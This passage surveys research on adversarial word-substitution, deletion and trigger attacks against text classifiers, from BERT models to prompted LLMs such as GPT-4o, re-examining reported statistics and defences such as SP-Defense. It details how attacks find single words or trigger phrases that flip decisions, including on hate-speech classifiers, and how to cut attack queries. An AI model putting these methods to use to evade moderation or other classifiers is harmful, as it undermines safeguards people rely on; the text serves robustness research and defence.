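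CLARE finds the most damaging replacement for every position before choosing which position to change first. A high share of nouns among its substitutions therefore means both that the classifier relied on nouns and that nouns often had a damaging replacement available. Li and colleagues suggest that topic classifiers depend heavily on characteristic nouns.

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) compared ten attacks on AG News, including two of their own, RJA and RJA-MMR. RJA changes words at random and tends to keep the changes that help. RJA-MMR also tries to undo unnecessary changes. MHA is an earlier attack based on random sampling. The table gives the part of speech of the replaced words.

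| Attack | Noun | Verb | Adjective | Adverb | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 68% | 9% | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| PWWS | 54% | 9% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| MHA | 54% | 9% | 21% | 4% | 12% |
| SememePSO | 48% | 9% | 15% | 19% | 9% |
| Genetic attack | 44% | 21% | 11% | 5% | 19% |
| Faster genetic attack | 34% | 11% | 22% | 14% | 19% |
| TextFooler | 31% | 10% | 39% | 10% | 10% |
| BAE | 30% | 14% | 13% | 41% | 2% |
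| RJA | 28% | 12% | 19% | 11% | 30% |
| RJA-MMR | 22% | 17% | 13% | 17% | 31% |

Nouns are the largest group of replaced words for only six of the ten attacks, although Ni and colleagues write that all the attacks focus heavily on nouns. TextFooler replaced more adjectives than nouns, and BAE replaced more adverbs than nouns. Adverbs made up 41% of BAE's replacements, which is hard to explain because they are uncommon in short news items. Ni and colleagues do not report how many words the percentages are based on or which classifier the attacks targeted.

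A preference for nouns also does not seem necessary for success. TextFooler and BERT-Attack had similar success rates on AG News in tests by Hauser and colleagues, although in this table nouns make up 31% of the words TextFooler replaced and 68% of those BERT-Attack replaced.

### Correcting for how common nouns are

News items contain many nouns, so an attack that picked words at random would also replace many nouns. To correct for this, we can divide a part of speech's share of the replaced words by its share of all the words in the texts:

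relative rate = share of replaced words / share of all words.

Random choice would give a rate of 1. Li and colleagues do not report how many words in their news items were nouns, so the shares of all words in the next table are made up for illustration.

| Part of speech | Share of all words (illustrative) | Share of words CLARE replaced | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 40% | 64% | 1.6 |
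| Adjective | 8% | 17% | 2.1 |
| Verb | 15% | 7% | 0.5 |
| Other | 37% | 12% | 0.3 |

If nouns are 40% of the words and 64% of the replacements, CLARE replaces them 1.6 times as often as it would if it chose words at random. With these numbers, it favours adjectives even more strongly, although it replaces far fewer adjectives than nouns. The noun figure depends heavily on the assumed 40% share. It would be 1.3 if nouns were 50% of the words and 2.1 if they were 30%.

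For attacks that skip function words, the comparison should include only the words the attack is allowed to change. Suppose function words make up 35% of the text. Nouns, at 40% of the text, are then 62% of the eligible words (40/65). BERT-Attack's noun share of 68% would give a relative rate of 1.1, which is close to random choice. TextFooler's 31% would give 0.5, so it would replace nouns half as often as random choice would.

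TextFooler's low rate may be due to where it gets its candidate words. Li and colleagues mention a news item in which CLARE could replace "cybersecurity" but TextFooler could not, because the word was missing from its vocabulary. News items contain many names and new terms, and an attack that finds no candidates for them has to change other words, even if the classifier relies mainly on the names.

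The same correction casts doubt on Ni and colleagues' suggestion that pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and other remaining words may be the second most vulnerable group. These words account for about 30% of the words that RJA and RJA-MMR replaced, but with the illustrative share of 37%, their relative rate would be 0.8. Also, when RJA adds a change, it picks with equal chance from the words it has not yet changed, so its replaced words should roughly match the mix of words in the text, apart from words that have no candidates.

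The step that undoes changes offers a better test. For a replaced word with saliency I, RJA-MMR proposes to keep the replacement with probability

p(keep) = e^I / (1 + e^I),

which is 50% for a saliency of 0 and 88% for a saliency of 2. If the classifier relied mostly on nouns, more of the noun replacements should survive this step. Yet the share of nouns fell from 28% for RJA to 22% for RJA-MMR, while the shares of verbs and adverbs rose. This is weak evidence against a special role for nouns, since RJA-MMR also searches for new replacements and the number of words is unknown.

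Changing a function word can sometimes flip a classifier's decision. In an example by Ni and colleagues, RJA-MMR changed "because" to "as" in "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers", and the decision changed from negative to positive. "Because" had a saliency of almost zero, so an attack that starts with the most salient words would have tried it late or never.

### Adjectives and adverbs in reviews

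The nouns in a news item often make its topic clear, while reviewers express much of their opinion through adjectives and adverbs. We might therefore expect attacks on sentiment classifiers to succeed more often when they replace adjectives or adverbs.

In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tested this on a convolutional network for Amazon electronics reviews. They replaced words only in certain pairs, such as an adjective followed by a noun, and always with a word of the same part of speech. A replacement adjective also had to have the same polarity (positive or negative) as the original, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.45 to it, and fit the sentence plausibly according to BERT. The network's original accuracy was 90.1%. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the share of correct decisions that were lost.

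| Replaced word | Accuracy after attack | Correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective before a noun | 86.2% | 4.3% |
| Noun after an adjective | 87.2% | 3.2% |
| Adjective after an adverb | 87.6% | 2.8% |
| Adverb before an adjective | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Verb before a noun | 88.7% | 1.6% |
| Noun after a verb | 89.2% | 1.0% |

Replacing adjectives before nouns was the most effective of the six attacks. Replacing nouns after adjectives came second and replacing nouns after verbs came last, so a noun's position in the sentence also seems to matter. All six had little effect compared with TextFooler, probably because their rules were much stricter.

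The figures do not account for how often each pair occurs. An adverb followed by an adjective, as in "very good", is probably less common than an adjective followed by a noun, and an attack on such pairs cannot change a review that has none. Adjectives after adverbs could therefore be just as vulnerable in the reviews that contain them.

One successful swap changed "good reception" to "fantastic reception" in a review that complained about how difficult it was to find a station. The network's estimated probability that the review was negative fell from 56% to 33%. "Fantastic" is stronger praise than "good", so the network may have responded to a real difference in degree, even though the swap did not change the reviewer's verdict.

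Singh and colleagues also turned successful adjective swaps into general rules and applied them to DistilBERT. With one word changed per review, DistilBERT's accuracy fell by 1 percentage point, compared with 2.7 for the convolutional network. With three words changed, DistilBERT lost this advantage, as its accuracy fell by 4.6 points and the convolutional network's by 4.4.

The comparison between topic and sentiment is indirect because CLARE and Singh and colleagues attacked different models under different rules. CLARE's figures show which words it chose, while the Amazon figures measure how much damage each kind of replacement did. A direct comparison would require running the same attack on both tasks and correcting each count for the mix of words in the texts.

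Some early attacks had rules for particular parts of speech. *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) attacked a convolutional network for IMDb reviews, starting with the most salient words. If a salient word was an adverb, the attack deleted it. If the word was an adjective and the best candidate substitute was an adverb, the attack inserted the adverb before it. Otherwise it replaced the word. Candidates included synonyms, typing errors that are real words, such as "god" for "good", and words typical of a film genre, which had to match the part of speech of the word they replaced.

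Samanta and Mehta chose to delete adverbs because adverbs mostly add emphasis, and a sentence often stays grammatical without them. However, taggers usually class "not" as an adverb, and deleting it reverses the meaning. We could learn little about the classifier from frequent changes to adverbs in such an attack, because its rules single out adverbs.

### Removing words from reviews

In *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (Samadi and Sullivan, 2024), the attacker deletes words instead of replacing them. The attacked model is a convolutional network trained separately on IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

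Samadi and Sullivan made 100 copies of each of 990 IMDb reviews, removed ten random words from every copy and counted how many of the removed words belonged to each of ten parts of speech. The network's decision flipped for 12,873 of the 99,000 copies, or 13%. Of the flipped copies, 81.7% had lost at least one noun, 77.5% a verb, 68.8% a pronoun and 68.4% an adjective. Samadi and Sullivan conclude that the network is most vulnerable to the loss of nouns and verbs.

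These percentages need a correction too. If a share p of a review's words are nouns, the chance that ten random words include at least one noun is about

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

This gives the 81.7% for nouns when p is about 16%. The 77.5% for verbs corresponds to a share of 14%, and the figures for pronouns and adjectives to about 11%. Such shares would not be unusual in English prose, so chance could produce the whole ranking. If a quarter of the words were nouns, 94% of all copies would lose at least one, and the flipped copies would have lost nouns less often than the rest. The percentages for the copies that failed to flip would show whether the ranking is due to chance, but Samadi and Sullivan do not give them.

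They then focused on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They trained a second neural network to predict which removals would fool the classifier. For each attack, they took 100 reviews, made 100 copies of each with random words of the chosen types removed, and kept the 100 copies that the second network rated most likely to succeed. They replaced each removed word with a placeholder. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on these copies when the attack could remove words of all three types.

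| Words removed | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 1% | 54% | 85% | 81% |
| 5% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 58% | 18% |
| 15% | 61% | 43% | 15% |

The paper defines these percentages in two ways, as a share of the nouns, verbs and adjectives and as a share of all the words in the review. In a 200-word review with 90 nouns, verbs and adjectives, 15% could mean 14 words or 30.

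On Amazon and Yelp, accuracy fell steadily as the attack removed more words. On IMDb, removing 1% of the words lowered accuracy more than removing 15%. Samadi and Sullivan infer that a few critical words matter more than the number removed. But each figure comes from only 100 copies, so chance could shift it by about 10 percentage points in either direction, or further if many copies came from the same few reviews. The second network may also have been better at picking successful copies at some removal rates than at others.

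The study also tested every combination of the three types on IMDb. Removing all three was the most effective overall, which may be because the attack had more words to choose from. The study did not test removing the same number of prepositions or random words, so it cannot show that nouns, verbs and adjectives are unusually vulnerable. The low accuracies on Yelp also do not describe typical reviews, because the second network had selected the altered copies for their chance of fooling the classifier.

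### Why removal is a different test from substitution

Removing a word only takes away its evidence, while replacing it also adds the new word's evidence, which may support either class. In the Naive Bayes example, replacing "quick" with "speedy" flipped the decision on the restaurant review. Removing "quick" would only lower the odds of a positive review from 2.16 to 1.44, leaving the decision unchanged. A synonym as typical of positive reviews as "quick" would not change the odds.

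Removing words of a given part of speech can therefore change a classifier's decisions even when replacing them with synonyms rarely does. If a news classifier relies on the noun "goalkeeper", deleting it may flip the decision, but replacing it with "goalie" probably won't, because "goalie" is also a sports word. Adjectives tend to have more near-synonyms than names do, and these often differ in strength or tone, so an attacker has more to choose from. Removal experiments test saliency more than they test which substitutions succeed.

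Removing a word also affects the reader differently. Deleting an adjective usually leaves a grammatical sentence, while deleting a verb seldom does. A review that loses several of its most telling words may no longer express a clear opinion, so the classifier's new decision may not be a mistake.

### Does changing the part of speech help an attack?

A replacement with a different part of speech may confuse a classifier because the sentence no longer resembles its training texts. In one of CLARE's comparisons, a news item described a network that a chipmaker "is building to deliver live television" to mobile phones. TextFooler changed this to "is consolidation to doing viva television", and BERT's classification of the item changed from science and technology to business. The noun "consolidation" is ungrammatical there, but it is also a typical business word, and its association with that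 class may explain the change just as well.

CLARE flipped the classifier's prediction on the same item with two small changes, one of which turned "live television" into "cable television". This replaced an adjective with a noun, but the phrase remained grammatical because English nouns can modify other nouns. BeamAttack changed "stopped being together" to "stopped being pants", replacing an adverb with a noun. The sentence is still grammatical but makes no sense.

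Matching the part of speech does not guarantee the same meaning either. In the example about thrillers, PWWS changed "I do not like this movie" to "I do really like this photo". "Not" and "really" are both adverbs, but the swap reverses the opinion.

Li and colleagues counted new grammatical errors with LanguageTool. The next table gives their results for BERT on AG News and the number of errors per changed word, calculated from an average text length of 46 words.

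| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | New errors per text | New errors per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 1.43 | 0.13 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.17 | 0.06 |

TextFooler is the only one of the three that checks part of speech, yet it introduced about twice as many errors per changed word as the other two. A masked language model already tends to propose words that suit the grammar, so a part-of-speech check may add little. The check is more useful for candidates from a fixed list, but it does not ensure that a word has the right form or fits its neighbours. Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms, so the true error counts are probably higher.

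When Li and colleagues removed CLARE's requirement that a replacement be reasonably probable in context, its success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, and new errors rose from 0.17 to 0.71 per text. Some of the newly permitted words probably had the wrong part of speech. But CLARE also had many more candidates of every kind, and sentence similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.61, so the extra successes may instead come from the larger choice or from changes in meaning.

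The BeamAttack study suggests that limiting changes in part of speech could make the altered texts more fluent but somewhat less successful at fooling classifiers. The study did not test this. A fair test would again need candidate sets of equal size.

### Errors by automatic taggers

All these counts depend on taggers, which make mistakes on altered and informal text. In one rumour thread, BeamAttack replaced a web link with a full stop. The tagger had split the link into five parts and labelled them as a noun, a name, punctuation and so on, but it gave the full stop a single tag. In another thread, the hashtag "#ParisAttacks" became "#terrorism". The tagger split the new hashtag into three nouns and also changed tags later in the text, so one replacement counted as eight changes.

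The researchers dealt with this by excluding one-word attacks that changed the number of tags, about 9.5% of the total. That removes the example with the link, but not cases where the tagger relabels neighbouring words without changing the number of tags. The problem is probably worst for rumour detection, which has the most links and hashtags, so some of the difference between rumours and propaganda may come from the tagger.

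A tagger uses the surrounding words to decide whether "building" is a noun or a verb. After an attack has changed several of those words, the context is less reliable, so it is safer to count replaced words by their tags in the original text. An attack that uses a tagger to filter candidates may also accept a word with the wrong part of speech, or reject a suitable one, if earlier replacements have already damaged the sentence.

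## Single words that flip many texts

Researchers can also measure a word's power directly, by putting it into many texts and counting how often the classifier's decision changes. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) developed such a measure in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, after noticing that many of the adversarial texts that existing attacks produce against BERT differ from the original by only one word. The table gives the share of successful adversarial texts that differ by a single word.

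| Attack | AG News | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.0% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 35.8% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 38.6% | 66.2% |

The same words also kept appearing in attacks on different texts. For example, inserting "online" at various positions repeatedly made BERT classify business news as technology news. An attacker who knows such a word needs less searching for each new text.

### Flip capability and the robustness score

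Xu and colleagues start with a set of texts that the classifier gets right and a list of words. A word can flip a text if putting it in place of at least one of the text's words leads to a wrong decision. The flip capability of a word w is then

κ(w) = number of texts that w can flip / number of texts.

The robustness score of a classifier covers all the words together:

ρ = number of text-word pairs without a flip / number of all pairs.

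In the next table, the texts, words and outcomes are made up.

| Text | "online" | "match" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reports higher profits (business) | flips | no flip | no flip |
| Retailer opens ten shops (business) | flips | flips | no flip |
| Striker signs for new club (sports) | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| Ministers meet for peace talks (world) | flips | no flip | flips |

"Online" has a flip capability of 3/4 (75%), and the other two words have 1/4 (25%) each. Seven of the 12 pairs have no flip, so ρ is 7/12 (58.3%). The average flip capability is (75% + 25% + 25%)/3 = 41.7%, which equals 100% − ρ.

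This always holds. Let A_ij be 1 if word j can flip text i and 0 if it can't, with N texts and V words. Then

ρ = (1/NV) Σ_i Σ_j (1 − A_ij)
= 1 − (1/V) Σ_j [(1/N) Σ_i A_ij] = 1 − average of κ(w_j),

because the expression in square brackets is the flip capability of word j.

An attack success rate is the same whether only one word can flip a text or any of 5,000 words can, whereas ρ is lower in the second case. But ρ is an average, so it can hide a few words that flip many texts. A classifier has a ρ of 99% if every word flips 1% of the texts, and also if 1% of the words flip every text and the rest flip none.

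### How gradients make the estimate affordable

Xu and colleagues used the roughly 20,000 words in BERT's vocabulary that consist only of letters, leaving out word fragments. With this list, a 43-word news item has 860,000 possible one-word changes. They tested every such change on BERT, which took 12 minutes per news item and 7 minutes per film review on one graphics processor. The totals were 197 and 115 hours, which implies about 1,000 texts from each dataset.

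Their faster method masks one position in the text and runs the classifier once. It then computes the gradient of the true class's log probability for the vector at that position. With e_w for the vector of the word w, the estimate is

log probability with w ≈ log probability with mask + gradient · (e_w − e_mask).

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results, which takes very little time. One run of the classifier and one gradient per position therefore give estimates for all 20,000 words. As an invented example, suppose the true class has a probability of 0.90 when the position is masked, so its logarithm is −0.11. If the product for "online" is −1.20, the estimate is −1.31, or a probability of 0.27, so "online" is worth trying in that position.

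The estimate treats the classifier as if it responded in a straight line, so the method checks the promising words on the real classifier:

1. It tries the substitutions in order, starting with the lowest estimated probability of the true class, and stops after 512 failures in a row.
2. It tries the words that have already flipped the most texts of the same class, each in its most promising position, and again stops after 512 failures in a row.

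The faster method finds only real flips but misses some, so it underestimates flip capabilities and overestimates robustness. For BERT, it gave a robustness score (ρ) of 91.5% on AG News and 86.4% on film reviews, while the full count gave 90.9% and 83.8%. If both counts used the same texts, the faster method found about 93% of the flips on AG News and 84% on the reviews.

### What a typical word can do

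In the full count, 95% of the words could each flip at least 6.5% of the news items and at least 12.4% of the film reviews. The robustness scores imply that the average word could flip 9.1% of the news items and 16.2% of the reviews. Xu and colleagues report that the top 0.1% of words, about 20, could flip "as much as" 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews. These figures seem to be the minimum for that group, since "Linux" alone could flip 49% of the AG News items.

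The typical word is close to the minimum, which suggests that many of its flips have little to do with the word itself. Almost any unrelated word removes evidence when it replaces the one the classifier relied on, and some texts are easy to flip anyway. A useful baseline would be the share of texts that flip when a mask replaces one of their words. If that share were 6% on AG News, a typical word would add only about 3 percentage points, while "Linux" would add 43. Xu and colleagues do not report this baseline, although their method runs the classifier on every masked text.

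Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an article from MIT's news office, reports the finding differently, writing that 0.1% of the words could account for almost half of all the reversals in some applications. The published figures do not support this. Each of those words can flip almost half of the film reviews, but even if each could flip every review, together they would account for only 0.6% of the flips (0.1/16.2).

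### The strongest words

Seven of the ten strongest words on AG News relate to technology. Substituting "Linux" should rarely flip an item already classified as technology, so nearly all its flips must come from the other three classes. If the four classes are equally common, it flipped about two-thirds of the items in those three. A football report is still about football after one of its words is replaced with "Linux", and Xu and colleagues conclude that BERT probably learned a superficial correlation.

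On the film reviews, most of the top ten words are negative, such as "never". The two classes are equally common, so a negative word that flips half of all reviews may be flipping nearly every positive one. Some of those flips may be correct, because putting "never" into a positive review can reverse its meaning, whereas putting "Linux" into a football report does not.

The top ten words on both datasets therefore fit the class-association explanation. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the strongest words occur in the training texts. BERT stores only fairly common words whole, so none of the 20,000 words is as unusual as "odoriferous". Familiar words can flip many texts, but these results can't show whether rarer words would flip even more.

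Xu and colleagues also deleted each of the ten strongest words from 1,000 training texts that contained it. BERT's accuracy, which had been close to 100%, barely fell on AG News. It fell further on the film reviews but stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. Putting the same words into texts that lacked them lowered accuracy far more on both datasets. A technology item usually contains other technical terms, so BERT can classify it correctly without "Linux", but a sports item has few words that would outweigh "Linux" if it were added. A word can thus have low saliency in the texts where it normally occurs and still be a powerful replacement word elsewhere.

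The next table gives the part of speech of the 1,000 strongest words.

| Dataset | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 899 | 41 | 55 | 5 |
| Short film reviews | 516 | 330 | 104 | 44 |

Without part-of-speech counts for the whole vocabulary, we cannot tell whether nouns appear here more often than they would by chance. But both rows draw on the same vocabulary, so the difference between them must come from the classifiers and their tasks. This supports the suggestion by Li and colleagues that topic classifiers depend heavily on nouns. The evidence here concerns replacement words, whereas the counts from earlier attacks concerned the words being replaced. The tags are less certain than usual because the tagger labeled each word without context.

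### Universal triggers

Researchers looked for words that work on many texts before flip capability was introduced. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for short sequences of words that push a classifier towards a chosen class when added to any text. The search starts with a neutral sequence such as "the the the" in front of each text in a batch. It then uses gradients averaged over the batch to find better words for each position, and repeats this with new batches.

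The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes" as an attack on an LSTM trained on SST-2. Adding these words lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. Adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues had used a lexicon to exclude sentiment words, because it would be unsurprising if adding "amazing" to a negative review changed the prediction.

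Wallace and colleagues tested three neural networks on SNLI sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. Adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut the networks' accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less. The researchers had used the gradients of only two of the networks to find the word, so an attacker may not need access to the model being attacked.

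Wallace and colleagues also tested class association directly. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with the class "contradicts" of any word in the second sentences. They then added other words with a high PMI for that class, without the gradient search. "No", "tv" and "naked" lowered one network's accuracy on the same kind of pair to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8%, respectively. Adding "no" could change a sentence's meaning, but adding "tv" mostly makes it ungrammatical. For these networks, word counts from the training data were enough to find words that flip almost every text.

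It was much harder to make contradictory pairs look as if one sentence followed from the other. The five best words for this lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the network. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks recognise "follows" mainly by the words the two sentences share. A trigger can't increase that overlap, because it is the same for every pair.

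Unlike word substitutions, triggers leave the original text intact and add words to it. They are also easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a way to generate triggers that look natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims for natural-looking triggers, arguing that simple rules can detect sequences like "zoning tapping fiennes".

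### An attack with 50 words

Flip capability ignores whether the altered text still means the same or even makes sense. "Linux" counts as flipping a text if it works in any position, including that of a verb or of "not". Xu and colleagues therefore built an attack, SP-Attack, that adds checks on meaning and fluency. It takes the 50 words with the highest estimated flip capability and considers each of them in every position, which gives 2,150 altered versions of a 43-word text. It tests versions drawn from this pool until it has found 50 that flip the decision or has run out. Among the versions that worked, it keeps the one with the highest score:

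score = 3 × sentence similarity − 20 × (perplexity of the altered text / perplexity of the original).

Perplexity measures how badly a language model, here BERT, predicts the words of a text, so a lower value means more natural wording. The weights make fluency count for much more than similarity. Raising similarity from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.6 points, but a 3% rise in perplexity relative to the original cancels that gain.

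The next table gives attack success rates against BERT. An attack counted as successful only if the sentence similarity was above 0.8. The columns headed "one word" count only successful attacks that changed a single word.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TextFooler, one word | CLARE | CLARE, one word | SP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 65.2% | 11.1% | 84.4% | 32.6% | 82.7% |
| Short film reviews | 72.4% | 35.6% | 90.0% | 59.6% | 93.5% |
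| SST-2 | 63.6% | 28.8% | 87.5% | 57.6% | 82.1% |
| Hate speech | 57.2% | 33.9% | 83.6% | 49.0% | 92.1% |

SP-Attack had the highest success rate in four of eight cases when DistilBERT is included, although it never changed more than one word per text. Against RoBERTa, it beat CLARE only on hate speech, by 86.1% to 84.9%.

SP-Attack has two advantages in this comparison. It uses the classifier's gradients to rank the words, while the other attacks use only its output. Its replacements also only have to meet the sentence-similarity threshold, while TextFooler must find near-synonyms. Tests by Chiang and Lee suggest that a single replacement should almost always meet that threshold.

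Crowd workers nevertheless rated SP-Attack's texts at least as highly as those of the other attacks. Xu and colleagues took 100 texts per dataset on which all three attacks had succeeded and asked two workers about each. For film reviews, workers judged that SP-Attack's version still belonged to its original class in 93% of their answers, compared with 83% for CLARE and 69% for TextFooler. For news items, the figures were 87%, 82% and 80%, but the sample was so small that these differences could be chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, SP-Attack's average similarity to the original was 4.02 for reviews and 3.47 for news items, both within 0.1 points of the other attacks. These averages are rough, because the two workers gave identical similarity ratings for only 42% of the reviews and 31% of the news items.

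The attack saves queries overall for someone with many texts to disguise. On film reviews, it needed 470 queries per text, while CLARE needed 1,460. But estimating the flip capabilities took another 12,242 queries for each text in the sample. With a sample of 1,000 texts, an attacker would have to attack about 12,400 reviews to save as many queries as the estimation used. Xu and colleagues also describe an insider who computes the list of powerful words and shares it with other attackers, who then don't need to run the estimation queries themselves.

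*Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (2025) applies a similar idea to pairs of words. Its attack on sentiment classifiers builds a dictionary of successful substitutions from earlier data and tries them on each new text. The attack succeeded on 99.7% of the texts and needed 27.5 queries per text on average, over 30% fewer than its closest competitor. This suggests that the same substitutions work on many texts.

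### Training against single-word changes

Xu and colleagues also trained classifiers to resist powerful words. Their defence, SP-Defense, continues training with altered copies of the training texts, each with one replaced word and its original class. It makes these copies in three ways:

- It puts a random word in a random position.
- It uses gradients to find the substitution most likely to cause an error. To save time, it computes one gradient for the whole text instead of masking each position in turn.
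- It inserts a word that is much more frequent in another class.

The third method is there because some attacks use words outside the classifier's stored vocabulary, which the other two methods never try. For each class y, it makes a list of every word t for which

log freq(t, y′) − log freq(t, y) > 1

for at least one other class y′, where freq is the word's frequency in the training texts of a class. The word must therefore be more than about 2.7 times as frequent in the other class. In the invented restaurant reviews above, "speedy" was three times as frequent in negative reviews as in positive ones, so it goes on the list for positive reviews. The defence then puts it into some positive reviews and trains the classifier to rate them positive anyway.

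The rule has no minimum count, so the lists probably include many rare words that appear more often in one class only by chance. Including them may be useful, because attacks can exploit these words too.

Half of each training batch consists of copies altered with gradients. For the other half, the defence selects at random from unaltered texts, random words and words from the lists. The table shows BERT's results before and after this training.

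| Dataset | Accuracy | Robustness, training texts | Robustness, test texts | SP-Attack's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% → 94.3% | 91.5% → 97.4% | 90.1% → 94.1% | 82.7% → 33.7% |
| Short film reviews | 87.7% → 87.5% | 86.4% → 99.8% | 77.2% → 83.1% | 93.5% → 61.8% |
| SST-2 | 80.6% → 79.3% | 74.7% → 90.0% | 76.6% → 80.5% | 82.1% → 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 94.5% → 93.7% | 72.6% → 96.6% | 71.4% → 92.5% | 92.1% → 64.4% |

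The defence lowers BERT's accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points and slightly raises it on AG News. Robustness rises by an average of 14.6 points on the training texts but only 8.7 points on the test texts, so part of the gain is specific to the texts used in training. The training figures may also be too high because the faster method estimates them with gradients. If the defence makes gradients a worse guide to which words change the classification, the method will miss more flips.

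Even when a classifier has a high robustness score, an attacker can have many words to choose from. On the test reviews, a score of 83.1% means that about 3,400 of the 20,000 words can flip an average review, compared with about 4,600 before the training. SP-Attack needs only one word that works, which may explain why its success rate does not always fall when the score rises. For DistilBERT on film reviews, robustness on the test texts rose from 72.7% to 79.6%, but SP-Attack's success rate stayed at about 73%.

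SP-Defense did better than two other kinds of training on AG News. SP-Attack succeeded on 66.2% of the items after training with random replacements alone, and on 62.7% after training with examples from A2T. Training on that dataset took 15 hours with A2T and 1.4 hours with SP-Defense. On SST-2, however, SP-Attack's success rates were almost equal, at 68.8% after SP-Defense and 69.5% after A2T. Since all these results combine the three kinds of altered copies, they don't show how much the lists of class-associated words contribute.

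Lei Xu's doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers* (2023), includes an earlier form of the single-word attack and a defence that needs no further training. The defence uses gradients to find the keywords in each incoming text and replaces them with words from a language model before the classifier labels the text.

SP-Defense helps much less when an attacker can change more than one word. CLARE's one-word successes against BERT on AG News fell from 32.6% to 19.0% of the items, but its overall success rate fell only from 84.4% to 81.4%, and TextFooler's overall rate fell from 65.2% to 60.9%. When the first replacement no longer flips the decision, these attacks usually find another word to change.

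## Large language models as classifiers and as sources of replacements

A large language model such as GPT-4o or Llama 3 can classify texts without training on labelled examples. The user describes the classes in a prompt, adds the text and asks which class it belongs to. Commercial services often return only the answer, so an attacker can't see the class probabilities that guide attacks such as TextFooler.

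### Attacks on prompted models

CEAttack, introduced in *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025), works without class probabilities by asking the model to rate its own confidence. It requests 20 guesses at the class of a text, then a confidence rating for each guess, from "lowest" to "highest". Each guess adds points to the class it names, with more points for a higher rating. The true class's share of all the points replaces its probability. CEAttack chooses up to five words at random, tries synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings for each, and keeps a replacement if it lowers that share. The altered text must have a sentence similarity to the original of at least 0.84.

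The next table gives attack success rates. The last row, from the tests by Xu and colleagues, gives TextFooler's rates against BERT classifiers trained on the same datasets.

| Classifier | Attack | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | CEAttack | 19.7% | 30.7% |
| Mistral 7B | CEAttack | 17.9% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | CEAttack | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | CEAttack, wider search | 28.4% | 14.8% |
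| BERT | TextFooler | 63.6% | 65.2% |

The wider search on GPT-4o used 50 candidates per word instead of 20 and began with the words whose deletion lowered the confidence most. It could change up to 10 words on SST-2 and 20 on AG News. It fooled GPT-4o on 27 of 95 film-review sentences and 13 of 88 news items. TextFooler also uses 50 candidates and starts with salient words, but it fooled BERT far more often. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, GPT-4o may be harder to search rather than more robust, because a verbal rating guides the search less precisely than a probability.

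Llama 3 and Mistral classified only 62% and 66% of the AG News items correctly before the attack, compared with about 94% for BERT, so a small change could probably have reversed many of their correct answers. In one item, about a film producer suing for $20m in royalties, CEAttack changed the classification from world news to business by replacing only "Producer" with "Producing", though many readers would have called the original item business news too.

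Other replacements changed a language model's decision even though they were plainly odd. Llama 3 rated the film review text "a refreshingly serious look at young women" as positive, but changed its answer when the attack turned it into "a blithely serious heed at young women". In a football report, "Injured Heskey to miss England friendly" became "Wound Heskey to senorita England friendly", where "senorita" is a synonym for the wrong sense of "miss". Formento and colleagues do not report how common the replacement words were or which class they were associated with, so their results can't show whether rare words or words typical of the wrong class work best.

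In a smaller test on SST-2, CEAttack's success rate against Llama 3 also rose with the number of candidates per word, from 8% with one to 33% with 50. In the main test, ranking the words by deletion instead of choosing them at random raised its success rate from 19.7% to 28.3%.

Formento and colleagues ran these tests with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, close to zero. At a temperature of 0.7, the success rate against Mistral on AG News rose from 38% to 78%. The replacement words may not have caused some of the extra flips, because the model can give different answers to the same text. Repeating the question with the unaltered text would show how many flips happen by chance.

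### Attacks that can see the probabilities

Language models look much less robust when the attacker knows the class probabilities and can change as many words as needed. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) tests six models with the same attack, a greedy search that starts with the most salient words and takes its candidate replacements from WordNet.

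Larger or newer models are not consistently harder to fool. On IMDb reviews, the attack succeeded on 98% of the texts against Llama 3 and 99% against DistilBERT, and changed about 7% of the words in both cases. Against DeBERTa, it succeeded on only 70% of the IMDb reviews but 95% of the Yelp reviews. Against T5, another language model, the rate fell from 99% on IMDb to 74% on Yelp.

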